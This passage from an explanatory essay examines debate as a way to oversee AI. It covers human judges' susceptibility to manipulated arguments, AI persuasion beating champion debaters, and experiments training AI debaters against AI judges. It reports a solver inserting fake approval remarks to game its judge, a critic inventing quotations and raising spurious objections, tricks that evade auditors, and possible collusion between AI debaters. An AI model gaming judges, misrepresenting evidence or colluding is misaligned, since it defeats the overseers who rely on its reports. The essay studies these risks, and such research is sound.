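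Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the actual culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so the difference may come from some stories being harder than others.

### Noticing a trick and resisting it

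After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any biased arguing. In the manipulated debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in the debates without manipulation. Only 30% could name the manipulated side, and 11% could also name the type of manipulation.

Judges who correctly named the biased side had chosen it less often than other judges, 48% of the time against 63%. Noticing a trick may help people discount it, but the question came after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who named the biased side were also no better than the others at finding the culprit.

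Participants with more experience of judging debates or taking part in them were not more accurate or consistently harder to sway. The same was true of those with more experience of solving detective puzzles, and familiarity with the particular bias made no difference. These were online participants who rated their own experience and familiarity, and they may have had far less experience than a world championship judge. The result therefore leaves open whether serious training would help, but it suggests that a course should do more than teach judges the names of biases.

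The judges' reasons would have given an auditor little warning that the presentation may have influenced their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical evidence, which is a sensible reason, found the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, though most of them had judged one of the two easier stories. In the manipulated debates, the judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

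A shift of 8.6 points can be enough to make training favour dishonesty. Suppose an honest debater normally wins 55% of the time. If only the dishonest debater uses a trick worth 8.6 points, the honest one wins about 46% of the time.

A debater comparing results would need about 520 debates with the trick and 520 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size. A student with 400 debates in a career would struggle to find it this way, although students also learn by copying winners and listening to judges' explanations. A training run with 10,000 debates would have more than enough data.

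### Persuaders better than world champions

Tournament judges do have experience of very persuasive people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Each persuader tried to convince online participants of a position on a British policy issue through text conversations. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards.

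The debaters chose the issues, could prepare for three weeks, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, but the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

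The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did across the different groups of persuaders. People were also very bad at telling when a persuader had made things up. These findings give some support to limits on how much a debater may write, which would also restrict the policy debater's tactic of making more arguments than anyone can answer.

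These results can't show how often a judge would be wrong after hearing two opposed AI debaters. Each participant talked to one persuader, with nobody to challenge false claims. The issues had no answer key, so a change of opinion might have been an improvement. The participants had no training and no duty to set their own views aside.

At least in writing, a judge who has heard world champions could still face a more persuasive AI debater. In a debate, both sides could be equally persuasive, and Michael's AI judge did better as its debaters improved. But equal ability won't protect the judge if one debater can make a claim in ten words that the other needs fifty to refute.

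### Debaters trained to win

Neither of these experiments trained an AI system against the people it had to persuade. Elasky and colleagues also did no training in their comparison of debate and open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters, but against an AI judge.

The solver and the critic were the same model. The judge, which stayed fixed during training, could solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems itself. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between rewarding the judge's approval and rewarding correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Developers need this stability on tasks with no answer key, because they can't tell when to stop training.

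Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or another reviewer, as if someone had already approved the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the fake remarks were absent late in training, although the solver still took shortcuts.

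The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything. A critic told to attack ended up behaving the same way. A tournament rule telling AI debaters to be fair will probably have just as little effect unless judges make them lose for breaking it.

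Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge accurate for longer and almost made up for its weakness, but made no difference with the normal judge. This suggests the right to reply matters most when the judge can't check the work alone. Software like that used in the New York debates could also catch invented quotations without any effort from the judge.

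A further test provides the best argument for training judges. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers used correct answers to train it as a classifier, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent, in which case even a critic that had found the right answer would struggle to persuade it with good evidence.

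A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the hacking got worse. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. It isn't clear whether any of this explains the extra hacking.

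All of these judges were AI models. A person would probably dismiss a solution that declares the judge convinced, and might be annoyed by the critic's capital letters and bold type. Long arguments are a more serious worry. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect on the people in the detective debates, though the effect was not statistically significant.

People can also change how they judge, as tournament judges have done when debaters adapted to them. Kenton and colleagues suggest, in discussing their results, that strong AI training will expose flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something prevents it. If they are right, a trained panel that applied the same standard to every debate would also fail eventually if nobody looked for new tricks.

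### What a verdict costs

People are also slow. A university debate has eight speeches of about seven minutes, and the panel then has 15 minutes to decide. Three judges therefore spend

3 × (8 × 7 + 15) = 213 minutes,

or about 3.5 hours, on one verdict. For 10,000 verdicts they would need about 35,000 hours, which is 20 people working full-time for a year. At the £30 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their debaters, this would cost over £1 million, even before the judges had any training or explained a result.

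Judges spend most of this time listening, but AI debates are usually written. The detective debates had about 600 to 800 words, which most people can read in around three minutes. If a single judge spent five minutes on each, 10,000 verdicts would take about 830 hours. But the detective judges were right only half of the time, so verdicts like theirs would be useless however little time they took.

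Longer tasks make it harder to save time. Kenton and colleagues point out that an AI agent's attempt at a task can be millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A million tokens is roughly 670,000 words, which would take a person about 45 hours to read.

In theory, debate can spare the judge nearly all of this. If the debaters halve the disputed part in each round, as in the example of counting primes, 11 rounds reduce a million tokens to a passage of about 500. If they write 200 words per round between them, the judge reads about 2,500 words, including the passage, and can finish in ten minutes.

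This best case requires that the debaters can always tell which half contains the flaw, which an obfuscated argument prevents, and that the judge can check the final passage quickly. If the two debaters instead made 37 factual claims each, as the AI persuaders did in their conversations, and each claim took two minutes to check, the judge would need almost two and a half hours. Limiting the number of claims would save far more time than teaching her to read faster.

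Judge training looks like less work by comparison. Testing a course would require about 1,460 verdicts, which would take roughly 240 hours at ten minutes each. The organisers would also have to prepare the debates and find the right answers, which could well take longer.

### AI models as tournament judges

An AI model that reproduced a good panel's verdicts would remove most of the cost, but early attempts did poorly. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could name the winning team in 22 championship debates with four teams each. GPT-4 picked the winner in about 35% of them, and a system that made a weaker model analyse one speech at a time did so in about 52%.

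Many of these debates were quarter-finals and semi-finals, in which two teams go through, and the researchers counted either one as a correct answer. Random guessing would therefore have been right 43% of the time. Opening opposition was among the winners in 16 of the 22 debates, so a program that always named that team would have scored 73%.

In *DebateBench*, Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025) gave three models WUDC's judging manual and the transcripts of 32 debates. The models' rankings had an average error of about 1, which seems to mean one place per team. Random rankings would be off by 1.25 places on average. The models' speaker scores came within five points of the judges' about 70% of the time. But the judges' scores varied so little that giving every speaker the average score of 80.25 would probably have come that close more than 90% of the time.

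Both tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Even newer models couldn't be expected to match every result, because expert judges agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of comparisons at the 2014 Round Robin. A model that imitated a panel perfectly would also have the panel's biases, so developers would still need to test it on questions with known answers.

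### Where a panel is worth its time

Kenton and colleagues expect AI models to give the verdicts in training, while people design the rules, audit the results and improve the procedure. People's work would then be much closer to that of an adjudication core than that of a panellist, though panels would still give some verdicts.

Developers could use panels to produce reference labels for questions that no test can settle, such as whether the shop's code will be easy to maintain, and then measure how often an AI judge agrees with the panel. If three judges each spent ten minutes reading and ten minutes talking per question, 300 labels would take 300 hours of judges' time. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger AI judge as the reference instead. Using both would at least show where the two references disagree, and developers could look more closely at those cases.

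Panels could also audit the AI judge during training. A random sample can easily miss a trick while it is rare, but training makes winning tricks more common. If auditors read 50 random debates at each of 20 points during training, they would have a 99% chance of seeing any trick that had spread to a tenth of the debates by one of those points, though they would still have to recognise it. One auditor could read all 1,000 debates in about 170 hours and pass the suspicious ones to a panel.

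The training algorithm doesn't use these audits, so the debaters aren't directly learning to fool the auditors. But if developers abandon every training run that fails an audit, they will gradually select for tricks that auditors miss. Auditors who had no part in deciding which runs to keep would help to reveal this.

Paying judges for 3.5 hours costs little compared with what the shop could lose by charging thousands of customers twice. For a single decision this important, the manager could afford judges who check every claim that matters, and a second panel if the first is split.

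A panel can't help much if the debaters don't oppose each other. Kenton and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad aims might work together to fool the judge. They think it would be better to train the systems to debate first, while they are still unlikely to collude, and then hold some full debates once the systems are in use. The manager can also test the critic, B, by occasionally putting a known bug into a code change and checking whether B reports it.
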